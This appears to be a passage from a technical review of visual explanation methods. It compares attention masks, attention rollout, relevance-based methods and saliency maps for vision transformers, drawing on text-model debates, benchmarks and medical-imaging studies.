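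Masks at different depths can mark different parts of an object. In a network trained to recognise bird species, one layer's mask marked the eye and beak, and a later layer's marked the plumage and feet. In a photograph of a climber, the earliest mask seemed to mark the rock, the middle one the harness and other equipment, and the last one the climber. These are selected examples, but the group also measured how well the masks matched the outlines of objects. The masks from one network overlapped the outlines by 61% for cars, 48% for aeroplanes and 41% for horses, compared with 20%, 10% and 30% for class activation maps. However, conspicuity maps, which don't use the classifier, matched the outlines of aeroplanes and horses better than these masks did. As with saliency maps, matching an outline is weak evidence about what the classifier used.

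Other designs apply the weights differently. *CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) computes one set of weights for the channels and another for the locations, and multiplies the feature maps by both. The result is still a grid of features that goes to the next layer, so the mask adjusts an intermediate step instead of determining what reaches the final one. Some networks give each location a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to sum to 1. Others either use a region or ignore it entirely, which makes training harder.

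### Self-attention in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer. The model adds a learned vector to each patch's token to encode the patch's position. It also has a class token, which starts out the same for every image and brings the total in ViT-B/16 to 197 tokens.

In each layer, the network multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, including its own. The closer the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

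$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and the softmax makes each row of $A$ add up to 1. Suppose $d$ is 64 and the dot products of one query with three keys are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 8$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$ lists the weights token $i$ gives to every token. People usually make a vision transformer's attention map from the class token's row in the last layer. They drop the class token's weight on itself, arrange the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

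This picture shows only a small part of what the network computed. Each layer has several heads, which are sets of query, key and value matrices that work in parallel and can give weight to different parts of the image. The base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the class token has 144 rows of weights for every image. Most maps average the heads, which can hide a clear pattern in one head when the others have flat patterns.

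The map also omits the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. A patch with a weight of 0.6 contributes little if its value vector is close to zero. After attention, each token passes separately through a small network, which the map also omits. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention weights.

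### Following attention back to the patches

An attention weight in the last layer connects the class token to another token, which may by then contain information from all over the image. Attention rollout tries to trace that information back to the original patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method for language models.

Rollout takes account of the residual connection, which adds each token's old content to what attention brings in. If attention alone would turn the tokens $V$ into $AV$, the layer's output is $V + AV = (A + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving this makes each row add up to 1 again. Rollout averages the heads and multiplies the results across the layers, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explainability Transfer?*:

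$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Take a transformer with two layers and only three tokens, the class token and the patches a and b, in that order. Suppose the attention matrices, rounded to one decimal place, are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

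In the first layer, patch a's token gives all its attention to patch b. In the second, the class token gives all its attention to patch a. After the first layer, the rollout matrix is

$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row shows that patch a's token is now half a and half b. After the second layer,

$$R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

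The class token's row is half of its earlier row, $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, plus half of patch a's, $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which makes $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$. The last layer's raw attention was all on patch a, so a map of that layer would give b no weight. Rollout gives b a weight of 0.3, of which 0.25 came through patch a's token, which already carried information from b, and 0.05 came from the class token's attention to b in the first layer.

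The network uses $A_1$ and $A_2$ but never computes $R_2$. Rollout is therefore a post hoc summary of attention masks, and Abnar and Zuidema also call it post hoc. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* still describes it as closer to the transformer's own flow of information than gradient-based maps are.

The calculation always gives the old token and the incoming information equal weight, even if attention adds a vector only a tenth as long as the token. It ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps. Because the attention weights are never negative, it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also produces the same map for every class.

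Tests of rollout have had mixed results. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer language model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. But the first layer's raw attention reached 0.69, so in this model choosing a different layer would have worked almost as well as rollout. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the deletion areas of the two methods differed by less than 0.01.

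Rollout also needs a class token that can attend to the whole image in every layer. Many newer transformers limit attention to local windows, combine it with convolutions or replace the softmax. Nishankar and colleagues could compute rollout for only one of the seven transformer designs they tested. On that design, the maps stayed stable when the image changed slightly, but they located objects poorly.

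In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) try to improve rollout by computing it separately for each head, keeping only weights well above that head's average, and then combining the heads. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this improved the deletion area from 0.345 to 0.323 and the insertion area from 0.848 to 0.867, but these gains are small compared with the variation between images. The method also multiplies each head's weights by those of the same-numbered head in the next layer. This assumes that information passes only between heads with the same number, but the network mixes the heads' outputs after every layer.

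### Making the map depend on the class

A gradient can show which attention weights matter to a particular class. Suppose an image contains a cat and a dog, and the class token gives the cat a weight of 0.6 and the dog 0.3. If the derivatives of the "cat" score with respect to these weights are 2 and −1, multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 1.2 and −0.3. Keeping only the positive product leaves the cat. For the "dog" score, the derivatives might be −1 and 2, which leaves the dog with 0.6. Gradient attention rollout multiplies the weights and removes negative products in this way in every layer before combining the layers.

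The method that Chefer and colleagues proposed uses relevance in place of the plain attention weight. They pass relevance back from the chosen class through all the layers, much as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does, and multiply the relevance $R$ of each attention weight by its gradient $\nabla A$. They discard negative products, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

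$$\bar{A} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big]$$

Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the final map, again from the class token's row. The group tested it on ImageNet by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how fast accuracy fell. They also compared the maps with outlines of objects in 4,276 photographs:

| Method | Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) | Overlap with outlines (higher is better) |
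|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0% | 46.4% |
| Attention rollout | 20.1% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1% | 40.8% |
| Chefer's method, last layer only | 18.0% | 59.9% |
| Chefer's method, all layers | 17.0% | 62.0% |

Using the last layer alone works nearly as well as using all the layers, so most of the improvement comes from the gradients and relevance rather than from tracing attention through the network. The poor result for Grad-CAM applies to only one of its many adaptations to transformers, and another did well in the breast MRI study.

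Without the negative products, the map can't show evidence against a class. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps both signs and doesn't use rollout. It passes relevance from the class score back to the pixels, using rules for each operation in a transformer.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and their rule divides the relevance of each product equally between the two. Suppose an output of 3 is the sum of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and its relevance is also 3. The first product gets 2, of which 1 goes to the attention weight and 1 to the value. The second gets 1, which splits into 0.5 and 0.5. The relevance that reaches the attention weights then passes back through the softmax:

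$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input to the softmax and $s_i$ is the resulting weight. If $x_i$ and the total relevance are both positive, a token gets positive relevance only if its share of the relevance is larger than its share of the attention, so a large attention weight alone isn't enough. The normalisation steps, which rescale the tokens, pass relevance back unchanged.

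Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on ViT-B/16 by removing patches in order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and measuring the area between the two curves. Their method scored 6.19 (higher is better), compared with 2.60 for gradient attention rollout, 1.31 for plain rollout and 0.01 for a random order. But little of this lead comes from the new attention rules. An older version of LRP, which sends no relevance through the softmax, scored 2.53 on its own and 6.06 with the noise-reducing rule that their method uses for linear layers. Users must tune a setting of that rule for vision transformers.

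The ranking also depends on the test. On the photographs of Mexican buildings, Ayyar and colleagues found that AttnLRP had a slightly better deletion area than rollout, 0.315 against 0.345, but a much worse insertion area, 0.552 against 0.848. *Revisiting LRP* also argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose some of the relevance because they ignore the position vectors.

### Bright patches in the background

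Attention maps from many large vision transformers have isolated bright spots on empty sky or plain walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others. In DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, these tokens made up 2.4% of the patch tokens. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Similar tokens were present in networks trained on labels or captions, but not in the original DINO, whose clean attention maps had helped make the technique popular.

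The long tokens sit on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, so the network loses little by overwriting them. To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to read information from single tokens. These models correctly predicted a token's position in the image 42% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 23% of the time for long ones. But the long tokens held more information about the whole image. Given one randomly chosen token, a classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time if the token was long and 17% if it was ordinary.

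The group conclude that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on the sky may therefore correctly show which token the class token drew on but still mislead viewers about which part of the image mattered, because that token no longer describes the sky.

The proposed remedy is to give the network spare tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch. The network can store information in them and discards them at the end. With registers, the long patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smooth. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation and changed ImageNet accuracy by at most half a point. With registers, a program that uses DINOv2's features to find objects without labels located 55% of the objects in one collection of photographs, up from 35%. For OpenCLIP, the network trained on captions,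 the same measure fell from 39% to 37%.

Registers move the stored information out of the patch tokens but don't remove it. In one test, a register was almost as useful for identifying aircraft as a high-norm patch token had been. A register doesn't correspond to any location in the image, so the cleaner map omits any attention the class token gives it.

Registers also require training a new network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids this by finding the neurons that create the long tokens in an existing network and editing their activations. The number of networks that need either remedy depends partly on the definition of a long token. Darcet and colleagues chose their cutoff for DINOv2 by hand, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of tokens in each model. The second definition finds "outliers" in every network, including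 one with clean maps, so further tests are needed to tell whether the network uses them for storage.

Even ordinary patch tokens may not describe their patches as a reader expects. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied each network's final classification step to its patch tokens and checked whether the tokens on an object scored higher for the object's class than those on the background. They did in 98% of the photographs for a standard ViT-B/16, but in only 6% for a network of the same design trained with a different optimisation method, so that network's map of scores was usually inverted. Both networks classified photographs accurately.

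Attention uses the tokens' values, not these scores, so an inverted map doesn't prove that an attention mask is wrong. But it does mean that a token's position in the grid doesn't guarantee what the token contains. Registers don't reliably fix this. They raised the share of photographs with the expected pattern from 76% to 97% in the largest DINOv2 model, but lowered it from 64% to 41% in the next largest.

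## Are attention masks better explanations than saliency maps?

The main reason to prefer attention masks to saliency maps is that an attention mask displays weights the network used to compute its answer, so it can't misestimate them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* extends this argument to attention rollout, which it calls "a first-order property of the decision itself" because rollout comes from the run that produced the prediction and needs no gradients. The argument is sound for the weights in each layer but weaker for rollout, which summarizes those weights afterwards.

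Attention weights also don't depend on a choice of baseline or on whether 0 stands for black or white, both of which can change a saliency map. If an engineer changes the encoding and adjusts the biases of a vision transformer's first layer to match, every later value in the network stays the same, including the attention weights.

### What the weights leave out

The weights are only one part of the calculation. Suppose a very simple transformer has one attention layer, and its class token gives a weight of 0.7 to a husky's muzzle, 0.2 to the snow and 0.1 to a fence. The last layer turns each patch's value vector into points for each class. The class score is the sum of these points, each multiplied by the patch's weight:

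| | Muzzle | Snow | Fence | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Points for "husky" | 1 | 5 | 0 | |
| Weight times points | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Points for "flute" | −2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight times points | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The mask is brightest over the muzzle, but the snow contributed more to the answer "husky". The mask can't show this because the contributions come from the value vectors, which it leaves out. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, notes more generally that a token can receive a lot of attention without being important to the class.

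The example also reproduces Rudin's complaint that a photograph can have the same map for "husky" and "flute". The mask is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for both classes, although the muzzle counts for one and against the other. Whether saliency maps match in this way depends on the method and the photograph, but raw attention and rollout in a standard vision transformer always give the same map for every class, because neither calculation refers to a class. The last-layer attention weights also stay the same in a randomization test of the final classification layer, because the network computes them before it reaches that layer. Replacing the layer's weights with random numbers changes every class score but not the map.

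*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) defends using rollout on bird photographs on the grounds that each contains only one labelled object. That is reasonable for checking whether the network drew on the bird or the branch, but rollout doesn't show why the network chose one species of sparrow over another. For this, the paper adds a second method that weights the attention by the gradients of the chosen class score. But the network doesn't use those gradients to classify the image, so the result is a post hoc saliency map built from attention weights.

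### The debate about text models

The debate over whether attention explains a model's output began in language processing, where papers often highlighted the most heavily weighted words in a text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether such highlights are faithful. Most of their models classified texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. Others answered questions about a passage or judged how two sentences were related. The main models used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for every word. A single attention layer weighted these vectors, and the model computed its answer from their weighted sum.

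The first test compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when the researchers deleted the word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the measures put 70% of pairs in the same order. For film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with deletion. For messages about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. The gradient and deletion usually agreed better with each other than with attention.

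When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between the attention weights and the gradient rose to about 0.65 for both the film reviews and the sports messages. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers the correlation by mixing information between words. The vector for "film" may contain information from the whole sentence, so a large weight on that vector needn't mean that the word "film" mattered.

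In their second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether different weights would have changed the model's answer. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave practically the same output. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the model was just as sure that the review was negative with weights that emphasised "was". Shuffling the weights of this review typically changed the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jain and Wallace argue that a highlighted word can't be presented as the reason for an answer if weights that highlight quite different words would have produced the same answer.

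Different attention weights can easily give the same output if the encoder has spread the same evidence over every word. For example, if three word vectors would each contribute −2 to the score at full weight, any weights that add up to 1 give a total of −2. Moving the weights can change the output when the evidence is concentrated in a few words. This happened when a model had found diabetes in a patient's records, probably because a few words in the records were strong signs of the disease.

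Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation test but not their second test, in which they overwrote the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. Their main objection is that a trained part of the model computes these weights, so the test doesn't show that any actual model would produce the alternative ones. They also point out that a typical film review in the collection has 179 weights and only one output, so many combinations of weights must lead to the same answer. In their view, attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

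Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. This barely affected a model that sorted news articles by topic. Its F1 score, which combines how many true cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are right, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They left the news articles out of their other tests because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

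The second test retrained the model from different random starting weights. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied so much between retrained models that the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable. The third test trained complete models to imitate the original's answers while using different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, but when the imitation was equally close, the trained models' attention weights usually differed less from the original's than the hand-set weights did.

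The fourth test gives the weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help it. These are its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
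| Weights from the original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, and the imitating model's weights did much worse on three of the four, so the original weights aren't arbitrary. But a list of informative words would help the simple model whether or not the BiLSTM model had used those words. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the weights identify informative words than that they are faithful to the BiLSTM model.

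The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their imitating models should worry anyone who expects attention to give the only faithful explanation. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) finds the same pattern in debates about attention and saliency maps. In both, a method became popular through simple demonstrations, experiments cast doubt on it, and later experiments gave conflicting results. She also reports Neely and colleagues' 2021 objection to the correlation test, which is that many measures of importance agree poorly with one another. A low correlation with the gradient therefore does not prove that attention fails as an explanation, especially since the gradient can itself miss decisive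 evidence.

### What carries over to images

The correlations don't carry over to vision transformers, which have many attention layers, because these text models had only one. But the explanation for the correlations still applies, because a vision transformer also mixes information between patches before its last layer weights them. The high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found on patches of empty sky are an extreme case of this mixing.

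How well attention weights explain a model's output also depends on the type of attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information the vectors entering an attention layer contain about a text model's output, and checked whether the most informative vectors got the largest weights. The weights matched the information best with additive attention, which scores each vector with a small network, and less well with scaled dot-product attention, the type that vision transformers use. Their dot-product version was simplified for classification, so the result is only suggestive for images. They also found that the order of the weights was unreliable when the weights were nearly equal, which is a reason for caution about flat attention maps. Even when the most informative vectors got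 the largest weights, the test did not show which words or patches the information had come from.

The problem of alternative weights also arises in images. If a classifier needs only one of a cat's ears and both ears have the same value vector, the mask can put its weight on the left ear, the right ear or both without changing the answer. Saliency maps have the same difficulty with redundant evidence.

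An engineer can also easily adapt the test with equal weights to a convolutional network, by replacing its attention mask with a uniform one and checking whether accuracy falls. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network didn't need the mask, and the mask is little help in explaining how the network classifies images.

### The ProtoPNet authors' case against attention

Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and contrasted it with attention models. They argue that an attention model shows which parts of an image it uses but doesn't connect them to any known example. They include class activation maps among attention models, and say that these usually highlight the whole object. Models with part-level attention highlight a head or a wing. The user doesn't learn from either kind of model what about the highlighted area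 counted as evidence.

Chen and colleagues also ask how the network chose the region it attends to. RA-CNN, a bird classifier, uses a second neural network to decide where to look next, and nothing explains that network's decisions. MA-CNN combines feature maps into part masks, and nothing explains why those feature maps respond to one part rather than another. Someone could search the training photographs for the patches that activate a mask most strongly and show them to the user as prototypes. But the network wouldn't have used those patches to classify the image, so Chen and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unfaithful.

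Rudin makes much the same objection to saliency maps, and it still partly applies to ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues support the point with argument and example pictures, but no user experiment.

### The August 2026 benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Six methods use gradients at the pixels, two are versions of class activation mapping, two are built for attention, and three work by covering parts of the image. One network is convolutional and the other seven are transformers of various designs. The group ran attention rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16. They took the absolute value of every score and rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 before testing it.

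Two scores measured how well a map locates the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object, and the score is the share of photographs with a hit. This test is easy because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. A randomly chosen pixel scored 0.61. The energy score is stricter. It is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so a random map scores 0.18.

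To measure stability, the group slightly altered each photograph three times and recorded the largest change in the map. A score of 0 would mean the map didn't change. To measure faithfulness, they altered 224 values at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and repeated this 20 times per photograph. The faithfulness correlation compares the map's importance for each set of values with the change in the classifier's output. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

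These are some of the results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Energy on the object (higher is better) | Change in the map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | Not tested | 0.090 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | Not tested | 0.926 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.692 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | Not tested | 1.110 |
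| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.699 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.176 |
| RISE | 0.73 | Not tested | 0.186 |
| LIME | 0.87 | Not tested | 1.677 |

Rollout was the most stable method but located objects at about the level of chance. The two results are related, because the rollout maps were almost flat and so had little that could change. The plain gradient and integrated gradients scored practically the same as rollout at locating objects.

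Rollout's advantage in stability over Grad-CAM also depends on the software. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on 100 of the photographs with their own code, its average change on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94. Rollout would still be more stable, but by a factor of 3 instead of more than 20. Grad-CAM++ was unstable with both programs. It weights each location by a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero when every token affects every other, and on one photograph the change reached 523.

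A saliency map can get a perfect score in the pointing game even when much of its energy lies outside the object. Grad-CAM had a pointing score of 1.00 on three transformers, yet between 40% and 49% of its energy on those networks lay outside the object. The group computed energy scores for six gradient and activation methods on all eight networks, and no score exceeded 0.60. VarGrad scored at least as high as Grad-CAM on five of the eight.

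Grad-CAM did worst on two versions of EfficientViT, which replace the softmax in attention with a calculation that takes less compute. Its pointing scores fell to 0.70 and 0.55, and its energy on the second version was only 0.27. These networks still have a 7 by 7 grid of features, but the activations vary much less from cell to cell than in Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Nishankar and colleagues think this is why the map's peak falls in the wrong place.

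A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another. The rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, the correlation was 0.17. The networks also differ in size, so their design may not explain all of the variation in rankings.

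The faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores for individual photographs typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test on the 11 methods that ran on every network gave a p-value of 0.57, which means differences this large would be unsurprising even if all 11 were equally faithful. They may still differ in faithfulness, because altering so little of a photograph may have too small an effect on the output to measure. Rollout wasn't part of this test, but its correlation on ViT-B/16 was also close to zero, at −0.023.

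A second faithfulness score, which alters 448 values at each step, separated the methods slightly better, but the result wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. Rollout scored lowest on ViT-B/16, at −0.120. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 but −0.093 on another network. The benchmark gives good reasons not to use rollout to find objects, but it does little to settle whether attention is more faithful than gradients.

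### A medical study with a different verdict

Attention did much better in a study of medical images. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared last-layer attention with Grad-CAM and with the method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention, relevance and gradients. The study used images of colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and abnormal bones. For each kind, medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images. The researchers trained four copies of ViT-B/16 on each kind, one from random weights and three pretrained on ImageNet in different ways.

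Besides the pointing game, they measured overlap. They kept the brightest 5% of each map, drew the smallest box $T$ that contained it, and compared this with the experts' box $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap B|}{|T \cup B|}$$

Two boxes of 100 pixels that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. These are the results for the networks that had first learned from ImageNet without labels by the DINO method, with the pointing score before the overlap:

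| Images | Grad-CAM | Last-layer attention | Chefer's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.63 |
| Breast tumours | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.72 / 0.32 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| Abnormal bones | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.52 |

Last-layer attention beat Grad-CAM on 14 of the 16 networks in the pointing game and on 15 in overlap. Against Chefer's method, it won on 10 networks, lost on four and drew on two in the pointing game, but it lost on 13 in overlap. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the single most important place in an image and Chefer's method for everything else. Some of the differences are tiny, and with 50 images, one extra hit changes a pointing score by 0.02.

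Several differences between the two studies could explain why attention did badly in one and well in the other. The most obvious is that Nishankar and colleagues tested rollout, while Chung and colleagues tested the weights of the last layer. These two methods give different maps of the same network. The two groups also applied Grad-CAM at different points in the transformer, and the benchmark's repeat run shows how much such details can matter.

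The images differ too. Every scored medical image showed a disease, and the classifier only had to say whether disease was present, so a map that ignores the class loses little. Chance levels also vary with target size. Hitting a breast tumour half the time is impressive because the tumour is small, whereas Chung and colleagues warn that their large boxes around bones and the oesophagus inflate the scores.

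The network's earlier training can matter as much as the choice of method. Two networks with the same design both classified more than 99% of colon polyp images correctly. Last-layer attention hit the polyp in 36% of images for the network first trained on labelled photographs, and in 96% for the one first trained to fill in hidden patches. Attention maps that locate disease well in one network may therefore not do so in another.

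Neither result settles which map is more faithful, but the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues addresses that question more directly. In both its insertion and deletion tests, Grad-CAM scored better than rollout and last-layer attention when it explained a single class, but worse than both when the researchers averaged its maps over the classes. Which kind of map scores better can therefore depend on whether the user is asking about a particular class.

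### Filtering the attention

Ayyar and colleagues argue that attention is a useful signal once the noise is removed. Their filter keeps only unusually high weights in each attention head. A second version multiplies the weights by the gradients of the chosen class before filtering. On the photographs of Mexican buildings, adding the gradients improved the deletion area from 0.323 to 0.282, a larger gain than the filter alone brought.

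They also compared the maps with records of where people looked while identifying the style of the buildings, available for 284 images. The correlation was 0.410 for rollout, 0.450 with the filter and 0.489 with the class added, compared with 0.417 for AttnLRP and 0.388 for Grad-CAM. These correlations measure plausibility, since a classifier may well use something that people don't look at. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that removed patches starting from the most important and from the least important, AttnLRP came first with 8.69 and the class-specific filter second with 8.33.

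The gain from adding the class came with less stable maps. On a measure of how much a map changes with small changes to the image, where lower is better, rollout scored 2.34 and the filter reduced this to 1.76, but the class-specific version scored 3.59. That was still better than AttnLRP at 6.11 and Grad-CAM at 6.22. Together with the August 2026 benchmark, this suggests that attention maps are relatively stable partly because they aren't class-specific.

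### The two kinds of map compared

In the table, "proved" means that an entry follows from the method's definition or a counterexample, "measured" means that it comes from experiments, and "argued" means that it rests on reasoning without a direct test. The entries for attention refer to raw attention and rollout in a standard vision transformer unless otherwise noted.

| Weakness | Saliency maps | Attention masks |
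|---|---|---|
| Shows where but not how | Yes: a score for a region doesn't identify the feature that mattered (argued) | Yes, for the same reason (argued) |
| Same map for different classes | Nearly so for some methods, such as guided backpropagation, but Grad-CAM can separate classes (measured) | Always (proved) |
| Omits part of the calculation | The gradient can be zero for decisive evidence (proved) | The weights omit the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps (proved) |
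| Hides evidence against a class | Absolute gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM maps do; signed maps needn't (proved) | Always, because the weights are never negative (proved) |
| Unaffected by random weights in the last layers | Nearly so for guided backpropagation and some relevance methods (measured) | Completely so, if only the final classification layer is random (proved) |
| Depends on a baseline or encoding | Integrated gradients does (proved) | No (proved) |
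| Changes when the image barely changes | Often, and deliberate changes can redraw the map (measured) | Rollout changed least on ViT-B/16, but its maps were almost flat (measured) |
| Different maps for the same answer | Networks trained on the same task often give different maps (measured) | Text models kept their answers with very different weights (measured) |
| Marks places without evidence | Edges can appear in the maps of untrained networks (measured) | Large transformers store information about the whole image in background tokens (measured) |
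| Locates objects poorly | No gradient or activation map in the August 2026 benchmark had more than 60% of its energy on the object (measured) | Rollout was near chance on ImageNet, but last-layer attention usually beat Grad-CAM on medical images (measured) |
| Works on few networks | Gradient methods ran on all eight networks in the benchmark (measured) | Rollout ran on one of the eight (measured) |
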